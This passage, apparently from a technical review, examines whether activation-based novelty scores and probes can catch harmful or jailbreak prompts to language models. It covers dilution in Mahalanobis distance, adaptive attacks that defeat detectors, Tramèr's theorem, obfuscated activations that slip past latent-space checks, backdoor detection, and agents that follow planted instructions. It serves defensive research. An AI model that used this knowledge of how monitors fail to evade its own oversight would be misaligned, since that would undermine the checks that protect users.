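Activations can also contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs without the score reflecting it. Li and colleagues showed this by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to familiar and unfamiliar images together. They then computed Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

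A user can't copy this procedure, because it requires the unfamiliar images. Reusing the directions from another problem doesn't work either. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting two other collections, one of textures and one of plants and animals.

The reason irrelevant directions do so much damage is that Mahalanobis distance adds them all up. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, write its square as

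$$D^2(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where l_i is how far the input lies from the mean along the i-th of d perpendicular directions, and λ_i is the reference set's variance along that direction. Each term is therefore the square of a number of standard deviations.

In the earlier comparison with probes, a shift along one direction barely changed a score summed over 1,024 directions. With 4,096 directions and Gaussian activations, each direction contributes a term that averages 1 for a normal prompt and has a variance of 2, so the total averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90. If harmful prompts differ from normal ones by three standard deviations along a single direction, the term for that direction averages 1 + 3² = 10, so the total rises by 9, about a tenth of its standard deviation. The AUROC is then about 0.53, and a threshold that flags 5% of normal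 prompts would catch about 6% of harmful ones.

The table extends the calculation to other changes, with the AUROCs computed from a normal approximation.

| How the harmful prompts differ from normal ones | Average squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 4,096 | 0.50 |
| Shifted by 3 standard deviations along 1 direction | 4,105 | 0.53 |
| Shifted by 3 standard deviations along each of 34 directions | 4,402 | 0.99 |
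| 5% less variance in every direction | 3,891 | 0.05 |
| 5% less variance, and shifted along 1 direction | 3,900 | 0.06 |

The distance detects changes very well when they affect many directions at once, as a change of language or genre probably does. It can fail to detect a change that affects only a few, even if those few determine whether the model's answer is dangerous.

The last two rows show a worse effect than dilution, which can pull AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it. A difference in spread that is unrelated to harm can easily outweigh a harm-related one. Prompts that vary slightly less than the reference set look more normal than the normal prompts, which could be why the AUROC of conventional scores fell below 0.5 on plainly worded harmful requests.

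The standard deviation of 90 assumes Gaussian activations, and real activations aren't exactly Gaussian. A distribution with more extreme values would usually have a larger standard deviation, which would make the shift even harder to detect. The average of 4,096 holds for a reference set of any shape, as long as the set varies in every dimension.

Ren and colleagues observed dilution in a trained network. They used images in 100 categories as the familiar set and a similar collection in 10 other categories as the unfamiliar set. The two sets differed noticeably along the roughly 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the rest, they were about equally far from the mean, but those directions contributed much of the total distance, and AUROC was only 0.75.

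Their remedy, called relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one Gaussian to each category and another to all the familiar data together. It then subtracts the squared distance under the overall Gaussian from the squared distance under the category's Gaussian. Directions that don't distinguish the categories contribute about equally to both distances and largely cancel. AUROC rose to 0.81, and in a simulation where only one dimension mattered, it rose from 0.83 to 1.

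The remedy works only with a reference set already divided into categories, because with a single category the two distances are identical and their difference is always zero. It also removes only the directions that appear irrelevant in the familiar data. Li and colleagues found that the remedy gave vision transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

The same gap appears in text. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify newsgroup posts by topic, leaving out posts about Mac hardware. The better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance detected those posts with an AUROC of 0.57, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.91 on the same activations. Balachandran also proves that, for Gaussian groups with the same spread, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on the size of a shift but not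 its direction. A detector fitted only to normal data has no information about which direction matters.

Developers could reduce the dilution by dropping most directions, but it's hard to know how many to keep. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that some vision models needed only a few directions for strong detection, while others needed most of them. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector for language models, measures Mahalanobis distance after reducing the activations to their principal components. But it avoids some of the problem by learning from examples of attacks, as a probe does. It measures distance to a malicious reference set as well as a benign one, and it uses a separate set of jailbreaks to choose its layers.

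### Why a better model of normal data can detect less

Mahalanobis distance uses a crude model of the reference set, so a more accurate model of its density might seem the obvious improvement. Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect one would answer the wrong question. The probability that an input came from another source depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{other source})}{p(x)},$$

and a density model of normal data supplies only the denominator.

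They give an example with a single number for each input. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. A perfect model of the familiar values ranks inputs by their distance from 0. Its AUROC is 0.86, because it treats familiar values far below 0 as suspicious. A very bad model that places the familiar mean far below 0 ranks higher values as more suspicious, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible. If the unfamiliar values had a mean of −2 instead, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.08. How accurately a model describes familiar data therefore doesn't determine how well it detects a particular kind of unfamiliar data.

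Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real activations. They started with the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaced its estimate of the data's shape with a sphere. As they did this, the model described familiar images less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, moving from Mahalanobis towards Euclidean distance also improved most results, by up to 0.08, but made a minority worse.

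High likelihood for unfamiliar inputs is the most striking form of this failure. Li and colleagues cite several earlier papers in which generative models, which learn to produce data like their training data, gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. One explanation is that some of these models learn mainly how neighbouring pixels relate and learn less about what the picture shows. An image with simple local patterns can then get a high likelihood whatever its subject. A language model can likewise give a high likelihood to a prompt that repeats one sentence fifty times, even though hardly any user would send one, because every token is easy to predict after the first few repetitions.

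Likelihood also depends on how finely a model divides up the possibilities. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If the collection has as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of breeds assigns every dog a lower likelihood than every cat. These likelihoods don't help someone looking for animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

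The equivalent in text is the number of ways to word a request. Suppose one request makes up a millionth of all prompts and has 1,000 equally common wordings, while another is 100 times rarer but has only one wording. The rarer request's wording has a likelihood of one in 100 million, which is higher than the one in a billion for each wording of the more common request.

Ganguly and colleagues base T3 on the typical set, which is meant to fix some of these problems by testing whether an input resembles the bulk of normal data. Li and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the property you choose to compare. For example, in a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, a point whose coordinates are all 1 lies at a distance of 32 from the centre, as you would expect of an ordinary point. But the average of its coordinates is 1, and for ordinary points this average is close to 0,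 with a standard deviation of 1/32, so the point is 32 standard deviations out. The example doesn't refute T3, because T3 compares neighbours, but T3's developers still had to choose the encoders that determine which prompts are neighbours.

### How a change of coordinates changes the ranking

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) makes a more general argument, based on the principle that rewriting data without losing information shouldn't change which points are anomalies. For example, a temperature reading doesn't become suspicious when someone converts it from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Density-based detection violates this principle, even with unlimited data and a perfect density model.

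A one-dimensional example shows why. Let x follow a standard normal distribution. The density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so a density-based detector scores 3 as far more unusual than 0. Suppose we replace every x with its cumulative probability u = Φ(x), the share of the distribution that lies below it. The value 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes 0.99865. You can recover x from u, so no information is lost. But u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and the detector now gives both points the same score.

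The ranking disappears because density is probability per unit of length, and the transformation changes the lengths. An interval of width 0.2 around x = 0 contains about 8% of the probability, and it shrinks to a width of 0.08. An interval of the same width around x = 3 contains 0.09%, and it shrinks to a width of 0.0009. Each interval keeps its probability, so dividing by the new width gives a density of 1 in both cases.

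Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can not only flatten the ranking but also give points almost any set of densities you choose. In two or more dimensions, such a change can also swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. So knowing only that activations follow a Gaussian distribution doesn't tell a developer which prompts lie near its centre.

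This argument applies directly to densities fitted to activations. Rotating or stretching the activations doesn't change Mahalanobis distance, because the mean and covariance change to compensate exactly, but curved transformations do change it. Suppose the logarithms of some reference values follow a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the values 0.05 and 5 lie 3.0 and 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, so 0.05 is more unusual. On the original scale, the mean is 1.65 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so the same values lie 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, and 5 is more unusual. Nearest-neighbour distance is more sensitive to transformations, since even stretching one axis can change which points are neighbours.

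Successive layers of a language model also represent the same prompt in different coordinates, related by nonlinear transformations. Scores computed at different layers may therefore rank prompts differently, and an evaluator cannot tell from the reference set which ranking is right.

But the theorems prove only that harmful transformations exist, not that a language model's layers resemble them. A layer could represent prompts in a way that makes distance a good guide to novelty. Le Lan and Dinh argue that users need some reason to believe their chosen layer does this.

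Token likelihoods are different because a prompt is a string of discrete tokens, and the model gives each string an actual probability rather than a density. Renaming the strings without merging any leaves their probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their trick is "not directly applicable" to discrete inputs. They add that a similar problem arises there from arbitrary choices about which inputs count as the same, such as the choice of tokenization or language.

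Tokenization affects perplexity in particular because perplexity averages over tokens. If two models give a prompt the same total probability of 1 in 2²⁰, but one splits it into five tokens and the other into ten, its perplexity is 16 under the first model and 4 under the second. An evaluator who works with one model and one language avoids much of this problem.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the density of normal data by the density of some background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Relative Mahalanobis distance is a ratio of this kind. In general, the user has to choose a background that represents what anomalies might look like. This background is also the missing half of the ratio in Li and colleagues' argument. Much of the appeal of novelty detection was that defenders wouldn't have to guess what anomalies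 look like.

### Whether the criticism carries over to language models

Li and colleagues' only experiment on text used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, scores based on the model's confidence also accepted about 95% of pairs drawn from image captions, so they failed to separate the two. But these scores measure how sure the model is of its label, and the experiment didn't test activation distances or token likelihoods.

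A defender of novelty scores can reply that a language model learns to predict almost every kind of text, which requires it to represent far more distinctions than a network that only sorts cats from trucks. It probably represents the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, since a few harmful examples noticeably improved detection in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. Li and colleagues agree that broad training helps, as detection improved sharply in vision models whose earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come.

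This answers the dog experiment well but the dilution problem less well. The largest vision model that Li and colleagues tested was trained on internet-scale data, but it still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector fell well short of the oracle. Choosing the right directions closed much of that gap. A model that represents more distinctions also has more directions that are irrelevant to any one of them, so broad training could even make dilution worse.

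The breadth of pre-training text may be a disadvantage for likelihood scores, because that text includes crime fiction, news reports and forum posts about drugs and hacking. A model trained on it may assign a fairly high likelihood to a harmful request, even if few users would send it.

The other reply is that the scores often work. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Mahalanobis distance on a model trained on film reviews had an AUROC of 0.93 for newsgroup posts and 0.94 for news articles. The first part of the table above would lead you to expect this for such large changes of genre. Ren and colleagues' experiment with BERT, another language model, is a harder test, because the unfamiliar inputs were requests to an assistant that fell outside the tasks it supported. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.75 and the relative version 0.92. After further training on the familiar requests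 and their categories, plain distance reached 0.98. That training included no unfamiliar examples, so labels for normal data can sometimes bring out the directions that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. This result counts against Li and colleagues' claim that the approach is "fundamentally flawed", at least where normal use divides into clear categories.

In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) offer another partial answer from image classification. They split each activation vector into the part that determines the classifier's confidence in its chosen class and the part left over. The leftover parts tend to point the same way for familiar images of a given class, but not for unfamiliar images. Combining this signal with confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.849 over five combinations of network and dataset, the best of the 17 methods compared. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the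 signal weakens when unfamiliar images are very similar to familiar ones. The method also requires classes, which prompts to a general-purpose chatbot don't have.

Their comparison shows how unreliable the simpler scores can be. With a sample of about 13 reference images per class, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.836 on one transformer and 0.448 on another. The second figure rose to 0.778 when the whole training set was the reference, so much of the failure came from the small reference set. Performance also depends on how the input was altered. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on altered recordings of brain activity. Mahalanobis distance beat comparable methods on three kinds of alteration but did worse than guessing on a fourth.

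Li and colleagues are probably too pessimistic about what novelty scores can do in practice, but their central distinction holds up. A high score is evidence that a prompt differs from the reference set in some way, whether or not the difference matters. A low score may mean only that the activations don't capture the difference, or that it is too small a part of the total. The strong results of MTK, the jailbreak detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers, don't contradict this, because its 800 malicious landmarks give it some of the information that a pure novelty score lacks. Operators can do something similar by measuring how well a score catches the harmful prompts they have already collected. But they can't assume that the same score will catch a kind of harm they haven't tested, because directions that exposed one kind of unfamiliar image made others harder to detect.

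## The view that a check fails once prompts are optimised against it

An operator who tests a score on harmful prompts already collected learns how it handles similar prompts. But an attacker can write different prompts and choose one for its low score. On this view, a check on activations may stop working well once somebody has a reason to get past it.

Let H be the set of all prompts that a particular model answers harmfully, and let P be the set of all prompts that score below the threshold. The check misses exactly the prompts that are in both sets. If there are none, no wording can get a harmful answer past the check, but if there are any, an attacker needs to find only one, however many other prompts in H the check would catch.

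An operator can always remove the overlap between H and P by lowering the threshold until nothing passes. But P has to include nearly all ordinary prompts, so the check is useful only if some threshold separates H from P at a false alarm rate that users will tolerate.

Attackers face a constraint too, because the same prompt has to draw out a harmful response and keep its score low, and either goal can get in the way of the other. H depends on how the model responds, so a prompt disguised so heavily that the model no longer understands the request isn't in H.

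### Static and adaptive tests

A static test selects prompts from H without regard to the check and estimates what share of them falls in P. The prompts usually come from public collections of jailbreaks, whose writers were trying to beat refusal training and did not know about the check. Most of the results described so far come from static tests, including all of those for T3.

In an adaptive test, the testers know how the check works and try to write prompts that fall in the overlap and so defeat it, as Zhang and colleagues did with MTK. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that such tests are essential because calling a defence robust means that no attack gets past it, and the only evidence for that is that people have tried hard to find one and failed. They call tests against attacks that ignore the defence "of very limited utility".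 They also assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except perhaps a small secret that the defender can easily replace.

A detector might catch 99% of the jailbreaks in a public collection (a static test) and none of the prompts written to defeat it (an adaptive test). Both results can be accurate, because the first measures performance on that collection and the second measures performance where the detector is weakest.

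An adaptive test can show that the overlap contains a prompt, but if it finds nothing, the search may have been too weak. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that defeated standard attacks only because they hid the information those attacks use to improve their guesses. Inputs that beat these defences still existed, and other methods found them. The same could be true of MTK, which Zhang and colleagues could attack only through approximations.

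*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. The testers build a modified version of the defence that is certain to have inputs that defeat it, then run the same attack on it. If the attack finds none of those inputs, its failure against the original defence is very little evidence that the defence is robust. An adaptive test that passes this check is more credible, but it doesn't prove that the overlap is empty.

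### Why an average misleads

Suppose a static test shows that a check misses 1% of harmful prompts. An attacker who sends one prompt from the same source has a 1% chance of getting past it. For several prompts, the relevant formula is one that Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use for the chance that at least one of n prompts draws out a harmful answer. If attempt i succeeds with probability p_i, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

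$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If every p_i is 0.01, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63 for 100 attempts. So a check that stops 99 of every 100 prompts will probably fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times. With 500 attempts, the chance of a failure is over 99%.

A static test also has to be quite large to rule out a miss rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 300 harmful prompts will show no misses about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect score on 100 prompts is even weaker evidence, because a check with that miss rate gets one 37% of the time.

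The attempts may not be independent. If an attacker sends 100 slight rewordings of one prompt, the check might catch all of them or miss all of them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) derives limits for repeated false alarms, and the same reasoning applies to misses. If the check has a chance p of missing each of n attempts, the chance of at least one miss lies between p and np (capped at 1), whether or not the attempts are independent. For 100 attempts at 1% each, that range is 1% to 100%. Attackers can raise the chance of a miss by varying their approach.

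Treating each attempt as independent of earlier ones also understates what an attacker can do. A prompt normally gets the same novelty score every time, so an attacker who finds one that gets through can reuse it or share it. An attacker who sees which prompts the check blocks can also use those results to write the next one.

Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but causes more false alarms, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps in a task. Gao calculates that if a check raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps, and errors are independent, 40% of harmless ten-step tasks will have at least one false alarm.

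Small tests can miss rare failures even when nobody adapts prompts to defeat them. Jones and colleagues point out that safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model processes billions a day. They could often predict the worst case from a small test by measuring each prompt's probability of drawing out harm and extrapolating from the largest values. In 86% of their misuse forecasts, the risk they predicted for 90,000 prompts from a test of 900 was within a factor of ten of the true risk. But they assumed that the later prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, which isn't the case when someone writes prompts to defeat a check.

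Gao proves that an operator with at least 59 harmless cases can set a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence. This guarantee depends on the same assumption, that those cases and later ones are independent draws from one distribution.

Gao's experiments show that monitors can fail even in a static test. One experiment used AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an AI agent reads text containing planted instructions. Gao trained probes to predict from the agent's activations whether it would follow those instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao calls the sample insufficient because it fell short of the required 40 cases. Still, if the probe could catch even 10% of such cases, it would miss all 38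 less than 2% of the time. Two other monitors, set to allow 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates between 18.7% and 20%.

Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example of how little random testing reveals about the worst case. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a test with a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone trying to make it fail might find one quickly. The researchers therefore recommend adaptive tests even to developers who expect no attackers, because these tests can reveal failures that could otherwise occur by chance.

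### Tramèr's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for distrusting detectors comes from research on images. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with a few pixels changed so that the classifier labels it a dog. Classifiers that resist such changes are very difficult to build, so many researchers tried to detect altered images instead, which seemed easier. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is almost as hard as classifying them correctly, if the computing time needed is ignored.

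The theorem compares two kinds of program. A classifier f gives every image a label. A detector g gives an image a label or rejects it, which Tramèr writes as ⊥. Let x be an unaltered image with correct label y, and let x̂ be an altered version whose distance d(x, x̂) from the original is at most ε. The classifier is robust on x if it gives the label y to every such x̂, so the share of images on which it fails is

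$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{clf}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x})\neq y\}\Big].$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the maximum, a single bad x̂ counts as a failure on x. The measure averages these worst-case results over images. An adaptive test is likewise meant to find the worst case for each image.

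The detector has an easier task, because it may reject altered images instead of labelling them. It must still label the unaltered image correctly, or it could succeed by rejecting everything. Its failure rate is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{g(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ g(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector with failure rate β at distance ε can turn it into a classifier with a failure rate of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on an image x̂ and uses the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and copies its label. If there isn't one, it picks a label at random.

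To prove the theorem, suppose this classifier mislabels some x̂ within ε/2 of x. That can happen in three ways.

1. The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector fails on x.
2. The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an accepted image x′ with the wrong label. The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), x′ is within ε of x. The detector again fails on x.
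3. The detector rejected x̂ and every image within ε/2 of it. The original x is one of those images, so the detector rejects an unaltered image, which counts as a failure on x.

Whenever the classifier fails on an image at distance ε/2, the detector fails on the same image at distance ε, so the classifier can't fail on more images than the detector does.

Placing images on a line shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a cat is at 0 and a dog is at 10. The detector accepts anything within 1 of either, with the correct label, and rejects everything in between. It is robust at distance 8, because a cat moved that far is still short of 9, where images start to count as dogs. The classifier searches half that distance, 4, on either side of its input for images the detector accepts. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it, but the classifier searches from 0 to 8 and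 finds only cats. If the attacker moves the cat to 6, the detector still rejects it, but the classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds only dogs, and cannot recover the original label.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose you send 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If one digit of 000 changes on the way, the recipient gets something like 001 and can correct it to 000, the nearest valid message. If two digits change, the recipient gets something like 011 and can tell that something is wrong, since 011 isn't valid, but would correct it to 111. So this code can detect two errors but correct only one. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

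Tramèr also proves the reverse, that anyone with a classifier robust at ε/2 can build a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it, and otherwise uses the classifier's label. If this detector accepted an image x̂, altered by at most ε, with the wrong label, the classifier would have to give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x̂ and the original. But that point is also within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier would not be robust on the original. The new detector may, however, reject unaltered images that lie close to the boundary between two labels.

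### What published detectors implied

The classifier in the theorem isn't practical, because searching every image within some distance of another takes far too long when the detector is a neural network. Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published results are plausible, because turning a detector into the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector already used.

Tramèr converted the results of 14 published detectors in this way. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was more robust than any that researchers had built at the time, though none of the papers mentioned this.

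One of the 12 was the detector in which Lee and colleagues first applied Mahalanobis distance to a network's internal features. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with changes of up to 20 steps out of 255 in each colour value. Their results implied that a classifier could be right on at least 81% of images after changes of up to 10 steps. The best existing classifier was right on 59% after changes of that size.

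The gap varied widely. A detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) implied a classifier that got 74% of altered handwritten digits right, with changes of a size at which the best existing classifier got none right. That claim couldn't have been true, because changes that large can turn a typical digit into a different one. A detector by Yu and colleagues (2019) implied an accuracy of only 7%, against an existing 5%. Nine of the 12 detectors were ahead by at least 11 percentage points and the other three by 2 to 7 points, so "far beyond the state of the art" describes most of them but not all. Tramèr's estimates may understate the gaps, because they add up the different kinds of error a detector makes, which can count the same image twice.

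The detectors' claims could still be true despite these results. Unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier, and then the existence of a robust classifier that is too slow to use would not be surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely but acknowledges that the answer isn't known. Existing methods can already make a classifier fully robust on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on new images, which suggests that the limit is data rather than computing power.

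The more likely explanation is that most of the 14 papers reported static tests. The developers showed that their detectors caught certain fixed attacks and concluded that they could detect attacks in general. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors completely. Tramèr treats the static results as estimates of worst-case performance. That may be unfair to developers who never claimed that much, but the comparison shows how far static results can be from the worst case.

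Defences with mathematical guarantees are a useful comparison because a weak attack can't exaggerate their robustness figures. Among these, Tramèr found a classifier with 39% guaranteed accuracy for changes of up to 4 steps, and a detector with 37% for changes of up to 8. These results fit the theorem, which suggests that a detector should have about the same accuracy at twice the classifier's distance.

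### Why the theorem doesn't carry over to prompts

Tramèr's theorem assumes that every input has a fixed correct label and that an attacker may change the input only by a limited amount. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why attacks on language models meet neither condition.

There is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. What belongs in H therefore depends partly on the judge, whereas people can generally agree on the label of a cat photograph.

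There is also no natural limit on changes to a prompt. Image researchers limit changes to a picture of a cat so that it still shows a cat, because replacing the cat with a dog wouldn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. An attacker writing prompts doesn't have to stay close to an original, because the developer doesn't want harmful answers to any prompt. Without a limit, the theorem's starting assumption can't hold, because an attacker could replace the cat picture with a real photograph of a dog, which any useful detector would have to accept as a dog.

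You could limit how many letters an attacker can change. The number of changed letters obeys the triangle inequality, so it meets one requirement of the proof. But you can't tell from this number whether two prompts deserve the same treatment. Adding one letter turns "How do I get rid of an ant?" into "How do I get rid of an aunt?", which calls for a very different answer. An attacker can also reword a request completely without changing what it asks for.

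Even if these problems could be solved, the theorem would be less interesting for chatbots than for image classifiers. When an image detector rejects a picture of a cat, someone still has to work out that it is a cat, so turning a detector into a classifier is a real achievement. A chatbot can refuse a flagged prompt, which is usually the right response to a harmful one. A reliable detector would therefore produce a safe chatbot without any search, and the theorem gives no reason to think such a detector is impossible.

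The case against checks on language models must therefore rest on experiments. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found that latent-space checks, including novelty scores, could be made to miss harmful prompts. However, some probe designs were more robust than others, and evading the checks reduced the model's performance on a difficult coding task. The adaptive test by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, and its large differences between detectors also suggest that design matters.

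### What other theorems allow

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on a standard type of cryptographic assumption and on specially constructed models, which they admit may behave in contrived ways. The theorem applies to filters that score prompts with a small separate encoder, as T3 does, but not to scores computed from the model's own activations.

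The theory gives mixed results for defenders who can see inside a model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a program misbehave on a rare input called the trigger. The defender has a full description of the program and must decide whether a given input is the trigger. Defenders can provably do this for some simple types of program. In a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series. For general programs of reasonable size, there is provably no efficient method that works in every case, again under cryptographic assumptions.

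One of their examples, which they credit to Thomas Read, is especially relevant to novelty scores. It involves two formulas whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Writing two terms side by side means "and", and ∨ means "or". With four inputs, the formulas are

$$f=x_3x_4,\qquad f^{*}=\big((x_1\lor x_4x_2)\,x_2\lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3 .$$

The formulas f and f* give the same answer for every input except (1, 1, 1, 0), where f gives 0 and f* gives 1. Read's construction extends to any number of inputs, and with 20 the two formulas disagree on only about one input in a million. A defender can't recognise that input by checking whether any single "and" or "or" step in f* receives an unusual combination of values, because every step receives each possible combination at least one-eighth of the time, however long the formula is. Scoring all the steps together doesn't help either, because every input produces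 a different overall pattern and all the patterns are equally rare.

The defender can solve the problem by multiplying out f*. The 20-input version then contains a term that is 1 only when the first 19 inputs are all 1, which has a 1 in 524,288 chance of happening when the inputs are random. The trigger makes that term equal to 1, so the trigger now stands out. Whether an internal check works can thus depend on how a program carries out a calculation, even when its answers stay the same. Le Lan and Dinh's argument that a change of coordinates can reverse a ranking of anomalies has a similar consequence.

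These results about backdoors don't settle the question for jailbreaks. In Christiano and colleagues' setup, the attacker can modify the program, but the trigger is chosen at random. A jailbreaker usually can't modify the model, which helps the defender, but can choose the prompt, which helps the attacker.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees against attackers who can choose any input. Its classifier can decline to answer, and it receives the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding. If the correct labels follow a sufficiently simple rule, the method makes few errors on the batch and declines few ordinary inputs, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. T3 also processes prompts in batches, but it has no such guarantee, and nobody has shown that harmfulness follows a simple rule.

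This kind of guarantee has been hard to turn into a practical defence. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Two Heads are Better than One* that the method of Goldwasser and colleagues did poorly with deep networks under strong attacks. Palumbo's group went back to limited changes and combined the same two advantages with the construction from the reverse half of Tramèr's theorem. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps, their defence handled 73.9% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result.

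No theorem shows that every latent-space check on a language model must fail. A developer might still find a model and a check for which H and P don't overlap at a tolerable false alarm rate. A good static result can't show that they have, because it puts no upper limit on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

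## The view that internal checks are worth keeping as one layer of defence

Developers who run probes in public chatbots mostly accept that a determined attacker can get past them. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Google's Gemini models, write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of new safeguards, also acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

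Both companies have developed probes for their commercial models anyway. A probe takes almost no compute to run, catches most ordinary misuse and can pass doubtful cases to a stronger check. Many people who ask a chatbot for harmful help are presumably not skilled attackers, so a check that fails against the best attackers can still prevent a lot of harm.

### What a probe costs

The obvious alternative to an internal check is to have a second language model read every prompt. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model already computes.

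*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed by a linear probe and a separate language model in an example. If a model has 46 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each, a probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

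### Turning token scores into one decision

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to filter because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The probes also have to handle prompts of very different lengths, since a user can paste in entire codebases.

The simplest design is the mean-pooled linear probe from the first section, which averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 8, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. With 50 harmless tokens around the request, the average is 5 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it, the average falls to −0.999 and the probe does not flag it.

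An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation vector x_j into a vector y_j. The probe then has several "heads", each with a learned vector q_h that sets a token's weight and another, v_h, that sets its score:

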